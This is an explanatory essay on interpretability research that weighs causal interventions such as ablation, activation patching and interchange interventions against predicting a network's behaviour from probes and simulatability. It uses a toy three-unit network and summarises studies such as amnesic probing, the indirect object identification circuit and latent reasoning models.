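# Causal intervention and prediction as rival goals of interpretability research on neural networks

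## Changing a network and predicting it: two different questions

Interpretability research studies what happens inside neural networks, the systems behind chatbots, image classifiers and most other current AI. A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of calculations. Developers write the training procedure, but training sets the weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine each calculation, and nobody knows in advance what role any weight will play. Researchers can still read or store any intermediate result, or overwrite it and let the rest of the network run.

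Researchers use this access for two purposes. Some edit a part of the network and measure how the output changes. Others leave the network as it is and predict its behaviour from what they observe inside it, including its behaviour on inputs unlike any they have studied. The two purposes often appear together. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to reach other practical goals, such as controlling it. But success at one does not guarantee success at the other, and a network with three units can show why.

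### Terms

Much of the research concerns transformer language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a list of numbers for each token. The numbers that an input produces at a given point inside the network are called the *activations* at that point, and a single position in the list is called a unit or neuron. Each layer has *attention heads*, which move information between tokens and determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it.

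A single neuron rarely stands for just one thing. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the hypothetical example of a neuron that responds to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers. An observer could learn little from its activation alone. Researchers therefore often look for a direction, meaning a fixed weighted sum of many neurons, whose value rises and falls with a single property of the text. They loosely use the word *feature* for any unit, direction or subspace (several directions taken together) that they take to stand for a property. Some features come from a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites activations as a few active entries from a large dictionary, so researchers don't have to name the property beforehand.

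A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts some property from a network's activations. To build one, a researcher runs labelled texts through the network, stores the activations and fits the classifier to the labels, leaving the network unchanged. In the talk *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*, Atticus Geiger gives the example of a probe for the language of a text. A probe can also be trained to predict what the model goes on to do, and Geiger suggests that probes of this kind could matter more for safety.

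An *intervention* is a deliberate change to the network's internals while it runs. The simplest is *ablation*, which removes a part's contribution by overwriting its activation with a neutral value, such as zero or the part's average over many inputs. The choice of value can alter the result. *Activation patching* instead copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a language model completes with "Rome". The researcher first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt with one saved activation replacing the original. If this shifts the model's answer towards "Paris", the patched part carries information about the landmark. Ablating the same part would be a less specific test,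 because the activation may also encode that the sentence is in English or that it states a location, and ablation removes all of this information.

*Steering* adds a chosen direction to a model's activations to shift its behaviour in a particular way. In the basic method that Geiger describes, a researcher runs angry texts and calm texts through a model, averages the activations for each group and subtracts the calm average from the angry one. Adding the difference to the activations in a later run should make the model's text angrier, and subtracting it should make the text calmer.

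Results of all these kinds depend on which inputs the researcher uses. Inputs like those the network was trained or studied on are *in-distribution*, and inputs that differ from them systematically are *out-of-distribution*. For example, in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to label strings of parentheses true or false. Every true string in training had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, properly nested, and every false string had unequal numbers. New strings of either sort are in-distribution. The string `())(` is out-of-distribution because it has equal numbers but faulty nesting, a combination absent from training. A network that only counts parentheses would label such strings true and a network that checks the nesting would label them false, although the two agree on every in-distribution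 string.

### Two quantities

Let h stand for an internal state of the network, such as an activation or the value of a feature, and y for the behaviour of interest. A probe exploits p(y | h), the probability of the behaviour among cases where the state h arises by itself. An intervention measures p(y | do(h)), the probability of the behaviour when a researcher forces the state to be h, whatever the input, and lets the later layers run as usual. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose ladder of causal questions treats observing and forcing as separate levels. Ablation and patching both set h to a definite value. Steering shifts h. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) write this shift as do(h := h + αv), where v is its direction and α its strength.

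The two quantities can differ greatly, as in a barometer example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation*. A drop in air pressure lowers the mercury in a barometer and soon afterwards brings a storm, so p(storm | low mercury) is high. Forcing the mercury down by hand doesn't change the air pressure, so p(storm | do(low mercury)) is just the ordinary rate of storms.

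The same can happen inside a chat model. Suppose, as Joshi and colleagues do, that activations at some layer differ between the prompts that the model refuses and those that it answers. Then p(y | h) differs from p(y), and an observer can predict refusal from the layer. This doesn't show that the layer produces the refusal, because an earlier layer may encode another concept that affects both these activations and the refusal, much as air pressure affects both mercury and storm. If a researcher overwrites the activations and the refusal rate changes, the activations influence refusal, at least under the conditions of the test. But they may not be the only route to refusal, and the edit may not work on a new jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round the model's refusals).

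### A network with three units

The following network is invented, and small enough to check by hand. Each input has a single property z, which is +1 or −1 equally often. The network has three units, A, B and C, and computes its output as

y = sign(A + 0.5C)

Unit A feeds the output at full weight and unit C at half weight. Nothing reads unit B.

On normal data, all three units equal z, so the sum is 1.5z and y equals z. A probe on any one unit can therefore predict y perfectly from that unit's sign. Setting A to zero makes the sum 0.5z, setting C to zero makes it z, and setting B to zero leaves it at 1.5z. The sign is the same in all three cases, so ablating any one unit never changes the output.

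Patching replaces a unit's value with its value on an input with the opposite z. Patching A changes the sum to −z + 0.5z = −0.5z, which flips the output. Patching C changes the sum to z − 0.5z = 0.5z, which leaves the output unchanged, and patching B also leaves it unchanged. The probability p(y = +1 | unit = +1) is 1 for all three units, but p(y = +1 | do(unit = +1)) is 1 for A and 0.5 for B and C, because the output still follows z when we set B or C.

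The data then shift so that A still equals z, but C equals −z and B is a coin flip. The sum is z − 0.5z = 0.5z, so the network's output still equals z. Anyone who watched only inputs and outputs would see no change. The table gives the results for both kinds of data. The probes keep the rule they had on normal data.

| Test | A (full weight) | B (not read) | C (half weight) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal data: probe accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
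| Normal data: outputs that flip when the unit is zero | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Normal data: outputs that flip under patching | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Shifted data: probe accuracy | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Shifted data: outputs that flip when the unit is zero | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Shifted data: outputs that flip under patching | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Accurate prediction from a unit therefore does not show that the network uses that unit. The probe on B is perfect on normal data although B has no effect on anything, because B and the output share a cause in z. A probe that reads all three units has the same problem, since many different weightings of them are perfect on normal data. If it weights them equally, its sum on shifted data is z + B − z = B, and its accuracy drops to chance. Mueller and colleagues warn that a probe on a real network may likewise find a subspace that correlates with a concept but plays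 no part in how the concept affects the output.

The ablation results mislead in the opposite direction. On normal data, zeroing either A or C alone changes no output, yet the output depends on nothing else. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, compares such cases to two children who throw rocks at the same bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would break the bottle, so a test that removes one rock at a time would wrongly find that neither matters. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the structure as an OR gate, in which either of two parts is enough for the output. Corrupting one part of a working run changes nothing because the other part is intact. Restoring one part of a corrupted run brings the behaviour back, so edits that restore one part at a time find both. In the toy network, if A and C both start at zero, the sum is 0 and has no sign, and restoring either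 unit alone makes y equal z again. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves that edits which corrupt a working run cannot recover the whole of an OR gate. Most current methods for finding circuits (the sub-networks that carry out a task) rely mainly on such edits.

It is less clear how often this happens in large models. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated two exactly simultaneous, fully redundant causes in a large language model. More often the contributions add up, and a researcher who measures finely enough can see each one. This is also possible in the toy network. For an input with z = +1, zeroing A lowers the sum from 1.5 to 0.5 and zeroing C lowers it to 1, while zeroing B does not change it. A researcher has to record the sum, not just the final answer, to see that C matters.

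Averages can also hide an effect. On shifted data, zeroing A flips every output, but the share of +1 outputs is one half both before and after the edit, so p(y = +1 | do(A = 0)) equals p(y = +1). The outputs therefore have to be compared input by input. The usual measure is the *indirect effect*, which Mueller and colleagues define as the value of an output measure on a given input minus its value on the same input under the intervention.

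Both kinds of result also depend on the data, and not only in the toy case. Li and colleagues ablated the attention in their 270 parentheses networks by making every head draw equally on all earlier tokens. In-distribution accuracy fell by 0.6% on average. The same edit had large effects out of distribution, harming some networks and helping others, and these effects correlated only weakly (0.24) with the in-distribution ones. They guess that backup circuits make up for the loss on familiar strings but become unreliable on unfamiliar ones. Whatever the reason, an ablation that changes nothing on familiar data is weak evidence that the ablated part does nothing.

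The table makes patching look more robust than it is, because with the example's numbers each unit gets the same result on both kinds of data. If A equals z and C equals 3z, the sum is 2.5z and y still equals z, but patching A now leaves 0.5z and flips no outputs, while patching C leaves −0.5z and flips all of them. Heimersheim and Nanda limit any patching result to the prompts used to produce it.

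Some researchers intervene on a network to find out which parts of it produce a behaviour. They judge an explanation by its *causal faithfulness*, the degree to which edits to the network show that the explanation identifies those parts. Others want to predict what the unedited network will do on inputs they have not yet tried, and they judge an explanation or an internal signal by its *predictive value*, how well it forecasts that behaviour.

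## The case for testing explanations by intervention

Researchers who put causal faithfulness first accept that probes often predict well. They object that an explanation is a claim about what the network does with its activations, while a probe measures what an outside observer can do with them. Language researchers ran into this difference around 2020. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, recounts that probing flourished between 2016 and 2019. By then researchers had a long list of properties that probes could read off activations, which was easy to mistake for a list of what the networks relied on.

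### Properties that a network encodes but does not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested that reading by training networks on a task where a chosen property could not help, then probing for that property.

The task was natural language inference, in which a network receives two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. From a standard training set of 392,702 pairs, the researchers extracted the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense is constant in this subset, so it cannot help a network tell the three answers apart. They trained several sentence encoders (networks that turn a sentence into one list of numbers) on the subset, and others on an equally large sample of the full set, where tense varies. They froze all the encoders and trained a probe on each to distinguish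 past from present tense in a separate collection of sentences. The verbs in the test sentences did not occur in the probes' training sentences, so the probes could not succeed by memorising words.

The probes did about equally well on both kinds of encoder. For the simplest one, which adds up word vectors, accuracy was 82.4% when tense had varied in training and 82.2% when it had not. Guessing would score 50%. The team repeated the experiment for the number (singular or plural) of the subject and of the object. Across four encoders and three properties, the largest difference in accuracy was 2.6 percentage points.

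Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, a probe's accuracy at detecting tense in the simplest encoder fell from about 84% to 60%, which was still above chance and the same whether or not tense had varied in training. They also built an artificial task in which the answer depended only on whether two strings of a's and b's began with the same letter, and they inserted a c at a random place in half of the strings. A probe could detect the c well above chance, although the letter was irrelevant to the task. Smaller networks retained less information about it.

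These encoders are tiny by present standards, and none is a transformer, but the conclusion depends more on logic than on scale, because a probe can accurately predict a property that the network doesn't use. The researchers considered a negative result more informative, since a network can hardly use what its activations don't contain. They also thought probes could show the designer of a downstream system what information a representation makes available. Finding out whether a network uses a property it encodes takes a different kind of experiment.

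### Removing a property and measuring the damage

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed a test by intervention in *Amnesic Probing*. If a network uses a property, erasing that property from its activations should make the network worse at its task. They tried this on BERT, a transformer that predicts words from the text on both sides. Many probing papers of the time had studied BERT.

To erase the property, the researcher trains a linear probe for it and takes the direction w that the probe relies on. If w has length 1, replacing each activation h with h − (w·h)w removes its component along w. A second probe, trained on the altered activations, may find another direction that still predicts the property, so the researcher removes that one too. Elazar and colleagues continued until a new probe was at most one point more accurate than always guessing the most common label. Then they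 passed the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction layer and measured how often it still produced the right word.

Any large deletion might harm a network, so the experiment included two controls. One removed the same number of random directions. The other gave the network back the correct labels for the property and retrained the last layer. If accuracy recovered, losing the property was enough to explain the damage.

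The table gives the results for words that BERT could see in the input. Its accuracy before any removal was about 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
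| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe found phrase boundaries with 83% to 85% accuracy, yet BERT did no worse without them. Removing part of speech, however, did far more damage than removing random directions. In a companion experiment that hid the words from BERT, removing part of speech changed its guesses for small grammatical words to nouns and verbs, such as "rotate" in place of "and".

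Other parts of the result are weaker. The dependency test deleted nearly all of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and random deletion was almost as destructive. The paper also reports no correlation between probe accuracy and importance (p = 0.87), but with six properties it could have detected only a very strong correlation. The result for phrase boundaries depends on the setting. When BERT had to guess hidden words, removing information about phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while random removal lowered it only to 57.3%. In that setting, accuracy fell to 4.7% in both the dependency test and its random control, which by the paper's own rule is no evidence that BERT uses dependency information.

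Elazar and colleagues themselves urged caution about interpreting their results causally. Their procedure removes only what a linear probe can find, it may remove other properties that correlate with the target, and later layers sometimes recovered what an earlier deletion had removed. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, a 2025 re-test, supports their caution. It compared the original procedure with two more precise ways of erasing a property. In two of three cases, random deletion hurt the network more than the original procedure did, which never happened with the newer methods. Some of the early conclusions therefore rest on an imprecise method. Still, the random control exposed the problem, and a plain probing result has no such check on whether the network uses the property.

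### Structure that belongs to the data

A probe looks for a property that the researcher has named. Methods that search activations for structure without labels, such as sparse autoencoders, don't impose a human category, but they can still find structure that the network doesn't use. Activations are functions of the inputs, so regularities among the inputs reappear in the activations whether or not the network uses them.

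Suppose a network estimates the price of a house by adding a contribution from its floor area and another from its number of rooms. In the data, larger houses have more rooms, and the two quantities follow a curve. The network's activations will follow a curve too, and a method that looks for a compact description of them will find it. But the curve describes the houses in the data rather than the network's calculation, which would be the same if area and rooms were unrelated.

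A network's computations can produce structure in its activations that has no effect on its output. For example, a layer of ten neurons with activations h might affect the rest of the network only through one weighted sum, w·h. Any change to h at right angles to w then leaves the output unchanged. There are nine independent directions of this kind, and the activations may still vary a great deal along them. A sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct all ten activations, so it has to represent variation in those nine directions as accurately as variation along w.

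A sparse autoencoder can also divide up the useful information in the wrong way. Suppose a model stores a text's language (French or English) and tone (polite or rude) as two variables, which later layers read separately. A dictionary with separate entries for language and tone needs two active entries per text, but a dictionary with entries such as "polite French" needs only one. Training for sparsity therefore favors the second dictionary, even though no later layer reads language and tone in combination.

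These cases are constructed, so they show that the problem can arise but not how often it does. A researcher could also address it without intervening, by examining the weights or the later layers. Someone who only wants to make predictions may still find the curve useful, but the argument applies when a researcher presents structure in the activations as a description of the computation.

### From removing information to exchanging it

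Erasing a property can show that a network relies on it, but not what the network does with the property's value, and it may push the activations into states that no input would produce. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) therefore favours changing the encoded information over deleting it, and criticises earlier methods as either limited to removal or hard to control. The main causal methods in use today follow the same idea by copying values from one run of the network into another and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies.

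*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied a method from statistics to gender bias in language models. A prompt such as "The nurse said that" makes "she" a likelier next word than "he". Replacing "nurse" with "man" changes the ratio of the two probabilities, and the size of this change is the total effect of the word. The word influences the output through many parts of the network, and mediation analysis measures how much of that influence passes through a given part.

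To measure the indirect effect through an attention head, the researcher keeps the nurse prompt but gives the head the activation that it has on the man prompt. For the *direct effect*, the researcher changes the prompt and holds the head at its old value. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, writes the measure as a ratio, which for this case comes to

indirect effect = r(nurse prompt, head from man prompt) / r(nurse prompt) − 1

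If r is normally 4 and the transplant lowers it to 3, the indirect effect is 3/4 − 1 = −0.25, so this head accounts for a quarter of the ratio. Vig and colleagues found that the effects were concentrated in a small part of the network and that some components amplified or suppressed the effects of others.

**Activation patching.** The same logic, applied to every part of a network in turn, can locate a whole circuit. The standard exercise is indirect object identification. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives the example "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". GPT-2 small, an early language model, gets about 80% of such prompts right. A corrupted version of the prompt replaces the second "John" with "Mary", so that the answer should be "John". The outcome measure is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for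 "John". With invented numbers, a test of one head goes like this:

1. Run the clean prompt and save the activations. The difference is +3.
2. Run the corrupted prompt. The difference is −3.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the head's output with the saved one. The difference is now 0.
4. Compute (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (0 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.5. The head restores half of the behaviour.

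*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, notes that patching is most informative when the two prompts differ in a controlled way, as they do here, with only one name changed.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used experiments of this kind in *Interpretability in the Wild* to explain the behaviour of GPT-2 small with 26 of its 144 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes. "Name-mover" heads promote the right name, and "S-inhibition" heads suppress the name of the subject. They tested the circuit for faithfulness (whether it performs the task as the full model does), completeness (whether it leaves out parts that the model uses) and minimality (whether it includes parts that the model doesn't need). The tests supported the explanation overall but also exposed gaps that researchers could easily have missed if they had relied on a plausible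 story about attention patterns.

The direction of the copy also matters. Edits that corrupt a working run miss redundant parts, as in the OR gate, while edits that restore parts of a corrupted run miss some parts that have to work together. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a neuron that needs both the word "Peace" and information about the word "Nobel", which an attention head supplies. Corrupting either word, the head or the neuron breaks the behaviour, so all of them appear necessary. In a corrupted run, restoring the neuron is enough to bring the behaviour back, but restoring only the head or one of the words is not.

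For this reason, a single patching score is weak evidence. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends looking for four results together: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to held-out examples. The last of these already tests a prediction, though one about the results of further edits.

### Interchange interventions

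A circuit shows which parts of a network matter, but not what they compute. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) set out the conditions under which a simple algorithm faithfully describes a network. They worry about "just-so" stories, explanations that sound right but have no connection to the network's workings. They see little excuse for such stories, because researchers can measure and change every unit of a neural network exactly, whereas nobody can set the variables of an economy or a brain at will.

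The running example is a task with four shapes, split into two pairs. The answer is True if both pairs contain equal shapes or neither does, and False otherwise. An obvious algorithm computes Y1 (whether the first pair is equal) and Y2 (whether the second pair is equal), then checks whether Y1 and Y2 are the same. A network might get every answer right in some other way, and its correct outputs wouldn't reveal this.

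To test the explanation, a researcher runs both the algorithm and the network on one input, but replaces a variable's value with its value from another input. Suppose the *base* input is pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square. Y1 is True and Y2 is False, so the answer is False. The *source* input is square, pentagon, triangle, triangle, which makes Y2 True. If we run the algorithm on the base but set Y2 to its value from the source, Y1 and Y2 agree and the answer becomes True. The researcher then runs the network on the base and replaces the activations of the neurons that supposedly hold Y2 with their activations from the source. If those neurons hold Y2, and later layers use it as the algorithm does, the network's answer should also change to True.

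Geiger and colleagues define *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) as the proportion of such exchanges after which the network and the algorithm give the same output:

IIA = E_i [ 1{network's output under exchange i = algorithm's output under the matching exchange} ]

The bracket is 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they don't, and E averages over exchanges. If base and source are always the same input, the exchange changes nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a score of 1 for every variable means that all possible interventions have the same effect in the algorithm and in the network.

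Scores below 1 should be compared with a baseline. Suppose a network solves the task, but the researcher picks neurons that have no effect on its output. Swapping their values never changes the output, so the network agrees with the algorithm whenever base and source have the same value of Y2. If each shape is drawn at random from three options, a pair is equal one time in three, and two inputs share a value of Y2 with probability (1/3)² + (2/3)² = 5/9. The inert neurons would therefore score about 56%.

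In a trained network, a variable seldom has neurons to itself. *Distributed alignment search* looks for it in directions that cut across neurons. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) describes the assumption behind the method: some rotation Q turns the activation h into new coordinates z = Qh, in which each variable of the algorithm occupies its own block. Let D be a matrix that keeps the coordinates of one variable and sets all others to zero, and let I be the identity matrix. The exchange is then

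h_new = Qᵀ [ (I − D) Q h_base + D Q h_source ]

The researcher rotates the base and source activations, replaces the variable's coordinates in the base with those from the source, and rotates the result back with Qᵀ.

Suppose, for example, that the sum of two neurons' activations encodes the variable, and the difference between them encodes something else. The base activations are (3, 1), with sum 4 and difference 2, and the source activations are (2, 4), with sum 6 and difference −2. The exchange should take the sum from the source and keep the difference from the base, which gives (4, 2). Copying just one neuron's activation from the source would give (2, 1) or (3, 4), both of which have the wrong sum and the wrong difference.

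Q is not known in advance, so the method learns it by gradient descent, adjusting the rotation until exchanges in the network give the outputs that the algorithm implies. It then tests the rotation on held-out exchanges. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) includes an additional block of coordinates for activity that has no influence on behaviour, which should capture structure that belongs only to the data. The original method required a manual search over the size of each block. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) made the size learnable and applied the revised method to Alpaca, a much larger language model.

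An explanation can be incomplete even when it gets a perfect score. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced the method, found perfect alignments for two relations, equality between objects and entailment between words. But the entailment representation could be broken down into representations of each word's identity, while the equality representation could not. So the network may not have stored entailment as a single fact, even though exchanging it as one had worked perfectly. The researchers discovered this only because they thought to run further interventions. The score also means little if the search can use an arbitrarily complex mapping.

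### What each kind of evidence supports

The methods so far differ in the questions they can answer, and Joshi and colleagues use Judea Pearl's ladder to keep the questions apart. Its rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung does not establish a claim on a higher one. Their refusal example has already covered the first two rungs, and the table adds the third:

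| Rung | Question | A positive answer supports | It does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations correlate with refusal? | An observer can decode refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change refusal? | Edits here change refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or it will work on new jailbreaks |
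| Counterfactual | For one prompt that got round the refusals, which change would have led the model to refuse? | This change would have worked on this run | The same change works on other prompts |

Counterfactual claims are easier to test in neural networks than in medicine, where a doctor can't observe the same patient both with and without a treatment. A researcher can rerun the same prompt after editing part of the network. But the rerun doesn't show which other parts should stay fixed, and Joshi and colleagues argue that a counterfactual claim needs a model of the network that specifies this.

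Their three case studies apply the ladder to common practice, and two concern interventions. In the first, a researcher patches a set of components, sees the behaviour change and calls the set "the mechanism". The experiment shows that the edit is sufficient to shift the output, but other components might have the same effect, and the behaviour might survive without this set. Heimersheim and Nanda advise testing in both directions, which gives the researcher's claim more support.

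The second case is a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs activations well and has features with convincing labels. Many different dictionaries can reach a similar score on the training objective, so a good score does not identify a unique set of concepts. If sentiment and topic always change together in the training texts, optimisation cannot separate them, but more varied data can help.

In the third example, a steering vector reliably makes a model refuse, and the researcher concludes that the model "has a refusal variable". The experiment shows that the vector can produce refusal, but the vector may mix several concepts or exploit a shortcut that the model never uses by itself. Evidence that it works on other kinds of input and changes only the intended behaviour would strengthen the conclusion. Joshi and colleagues apply the same standard to researchers who care only about practical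 results, because success on a test task also has to carry over to the real task.

To find out how common such gaps are, they ran a pilot audit of 50 papers containing 186 claims. For each claim they recorded the rung of the method and the rung of the wording. They classed probing as association and patching as intervention. For wording, they classed "predicts" as association, "mediates" as intervention, and "encodes", "computes" or "the circuit" as counterfactual. Of the 185 claims with a valid score, 53.5% had wording on a higher rung than the method, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 44% to 63%. The rate was 64% in papers on circuit discovery and 35% in applied papers. Of the 36 claims that rested on purely observational methods, 23 used counterfactual language, which is two rungs too high.

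Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, made the audit's original annotations under human oversight, and a replication by seven models reached only moderate agreement (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.56 for the gap, where 1 is perfect). The humans checked 43 claims against the papers and found no errors in 84% of them. The team did not sample papers systematically. The audit also treated a claim that a component "may encode" something the same as a claim that it does, and many researchers use "encodes" to mean only "a probe can decode". When Joshi and colleagues excluded gaps that rested only on such conventions, the rate fell to 47%. They say the figure concerns how readers might take the wording and is no evidence that the findings are wrong. It still suggests that someone who reads only the claims will often think a causal question is settled when nobody has tested it.

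### A current case: models that reason without words

Latent reasoning models show what can happen when researchers test an explanation by intervention. Most reasoning models write out their intermediate steps in words. A latent reasoning model instead feeds its internal state back into itself for several rounds before it answers. These states, called latent thoughts, leave no text to read, so researchers have looked for recognisable patterns in them. In Coconut, a model that has to find its way through a graph, they saw what looked like a search that keeps several routes open and gradually settles on the right one. In CODI, a model that does arithmetic, they could decode intermediate results, as if from a scratchpad.

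Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, reproduced both patterns and looked for them where they should not occur. They trained a version of GPT-2 small on Coconut's curriculum but replaced the recurrent thoughts with fixed, learned tokens, so that no state fed back into the model. This model showed the same search pattern. They trained another version with recurrence but a shuffled curriculum, and its pattern was reversed. On arithmetic, the model without recurrence yielded correct intermediate results more often than CODI. The order of the decoded results did not match the order of the steps for long in any model.

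This part of the study involved no editing at all. A comparison with matched controls was enough to show that the patterns were not specific to latent reasoning. It could not show whether the thoughts did anything, so Aswal and colleagues removed them and measured accuracy again:

| Model | Graph task | Thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
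| Coconut, shuffled curriculum | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| No recurrence | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

Coconut's thoughts on the graph task appear to show a search through the graph, which was the more striking of the two patterns, but Coconut solves the task just as well without them. On arithmetic, the same architecture loses more than three quarters of its accuracy when its thoughts are removed. The version trained with the shuffled curriculum gets better at arithmetic without its thoughts, so they were harming its performance.

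Removal alone might mislead, since a model can have a backup route that takes over when the thoughts are missing. The team therefore also ran each model on a prompt with a different answer, patched in the thoughts from the original prompt, and measured how far the output moved back towards the original. On the graph task, patching restored nothing in any model. On arithmetic, patching all the thoughts together restored more than any other edit in Coconut, its shuffled version and CODI, although single thoughts had little effect. Aswal and colleagues conclude that the influence of latent thoughts is a matter of degree and depends on the task. Their main experiments use a small model, and larger ones may behave differently. But the researchers found the difference between the two tasks only by intervening, as it did not show in the activation patterns.

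## The case for predicting behaviour on unseen inputs

Most of the tests in the previous section show how an edited network behaves. People who use a model run it unedited on inputs nobody has tried, and they want to know what it will do. Some researchers therefore judge an explanation by how well it predicts the unedited network's behaviour, and they accept one that predicts well even if nobody has shown that it identifies a cause.

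### Simulatability

The idea dates from about 2016, before most of the causal methods above. An explanation has high *simulatability* if it helps someone predict the model's outputs. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two tests. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predicts the model's output for a changed version of the input. Counterfactual simulation changes only the input, so it is not an intervention on the network.

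A causally correct explanation can fail a test of prediction on unseen inputs, for instance if it is too long for anyone to use. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) mentions a view that connects the two standards by treating simulatability as a special case of faithfulness, in which a person or a language model, rather than an arbitrary program, has to make the prediction.

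Studies with people are expensive, so researchers have begun to use language models as the predictors. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, examined what the scores of these predictors measure. They gave a language model, the simulator, a description of a text-classification task, some examples of a classifier's predictions, and explanations of the classifier. The simulator then had to predict the classifier's output on new texts. The classifier was right on half of these texts and wrong on the other half by design, so a simulator that ignored it and always gave the correct label would score 50%.

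Given only the task description and the class names, the simulator scored above 70% on several datasets. Matching every correct prediction would give it only 50 points, so at least 20 came from matching the classifier's errors. It therefore reproduced at least 40% of those errors without any information about the classifier. Explanations added little for three of the four simulators and did not help the fourth. On a task with dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the class "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and another with words such as "Professor", yet both led to an average score of 71.2%.

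Replacing the class names with labels like "Class_1" stops the simulator from solving the task directly, but it creates another shortcut. The best explanation in that setting was a dummy that gave only the name of the predicted class. From it, the simulator could learn which label meant "surgeon" but nothing about how the classifier worked. A good forecast is therefore evidence for an explanation only if the forecaster would have done worse without it, and the same applies to forecasts from a network's internals.

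### Instruments, genes and tolerances

Li and colleagues, whose parentheses networks appeared earlier, ask whether a researcher who studies a network's internals only on familiar data can predict its behaviour on unfamiliar data. They defend such prediction as a standard of understanding in its own right, partly by drawing on the philosophy of science. Realists hold that the concepts of a successful theory, such as quarks, refer to things that exist. Instrumentalists hold that science aims to predict what we can observe, so a concept need only help with prediction. An instrumentalist about the mind may deny that beliefs are real internal states and still use them to predict what a person will do. On this view, a researcher may say that a network works with nested structure if that description predicts its answers, whether or not any identifiable part carries out the nesting.

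Li and colleagues also borrow a distinction from the vision scientist David Marr, who separated what a system computes, the algorithm it uses and the physical parts that implement the algorithm. Ablation and patching test claims about the parts, but the researchers want to know what the system computes and which algorithm it uses, and they treat the parts as clues to both.

Li and colleagues cite the precedent of genetics, where correlational studies are common. One such study linked red hair to a different response to painkillers. A doctor can use the link without assuming that hair colour changes the effect of a drug. Gene editing, by contrast, can mislead researchers. The editing method CRISPR can activate p53, which suppresses tumours. Experimenters who use it may unknowingly select cells with a defective p53 response, which distorts research on the genetics of cancer. Li and colleagues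 see no reason to expect that isolating a mechanism will be easier in a highly nonlinear network.

The comparison is a better argument for using correlations than for distrusting edits. A correlate such as the barometer forecasts well as long as the common cause stays in place. But an experimenter can set an activation exactly and rerun the same network, so selecting unusual cells has no direct counterpart in networks. The closest problem is that other parts of the network may respond to the edit in an unusual way.

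The practical argument for prediction is that AI models, unlike well-understood instruments, don't come with a description of the conditions under which they may fail. Li and colleagues suggest, for example, that internal structures associated with a language and with a task might show whether a model can handle that task in that language. A developer could use such a forecast to guide training or to warn users before a failure occurs. The forecast would have to be right about new inputs, but it wouldn't need an exact account of the mechanism.

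### Two rules that agree on the training data

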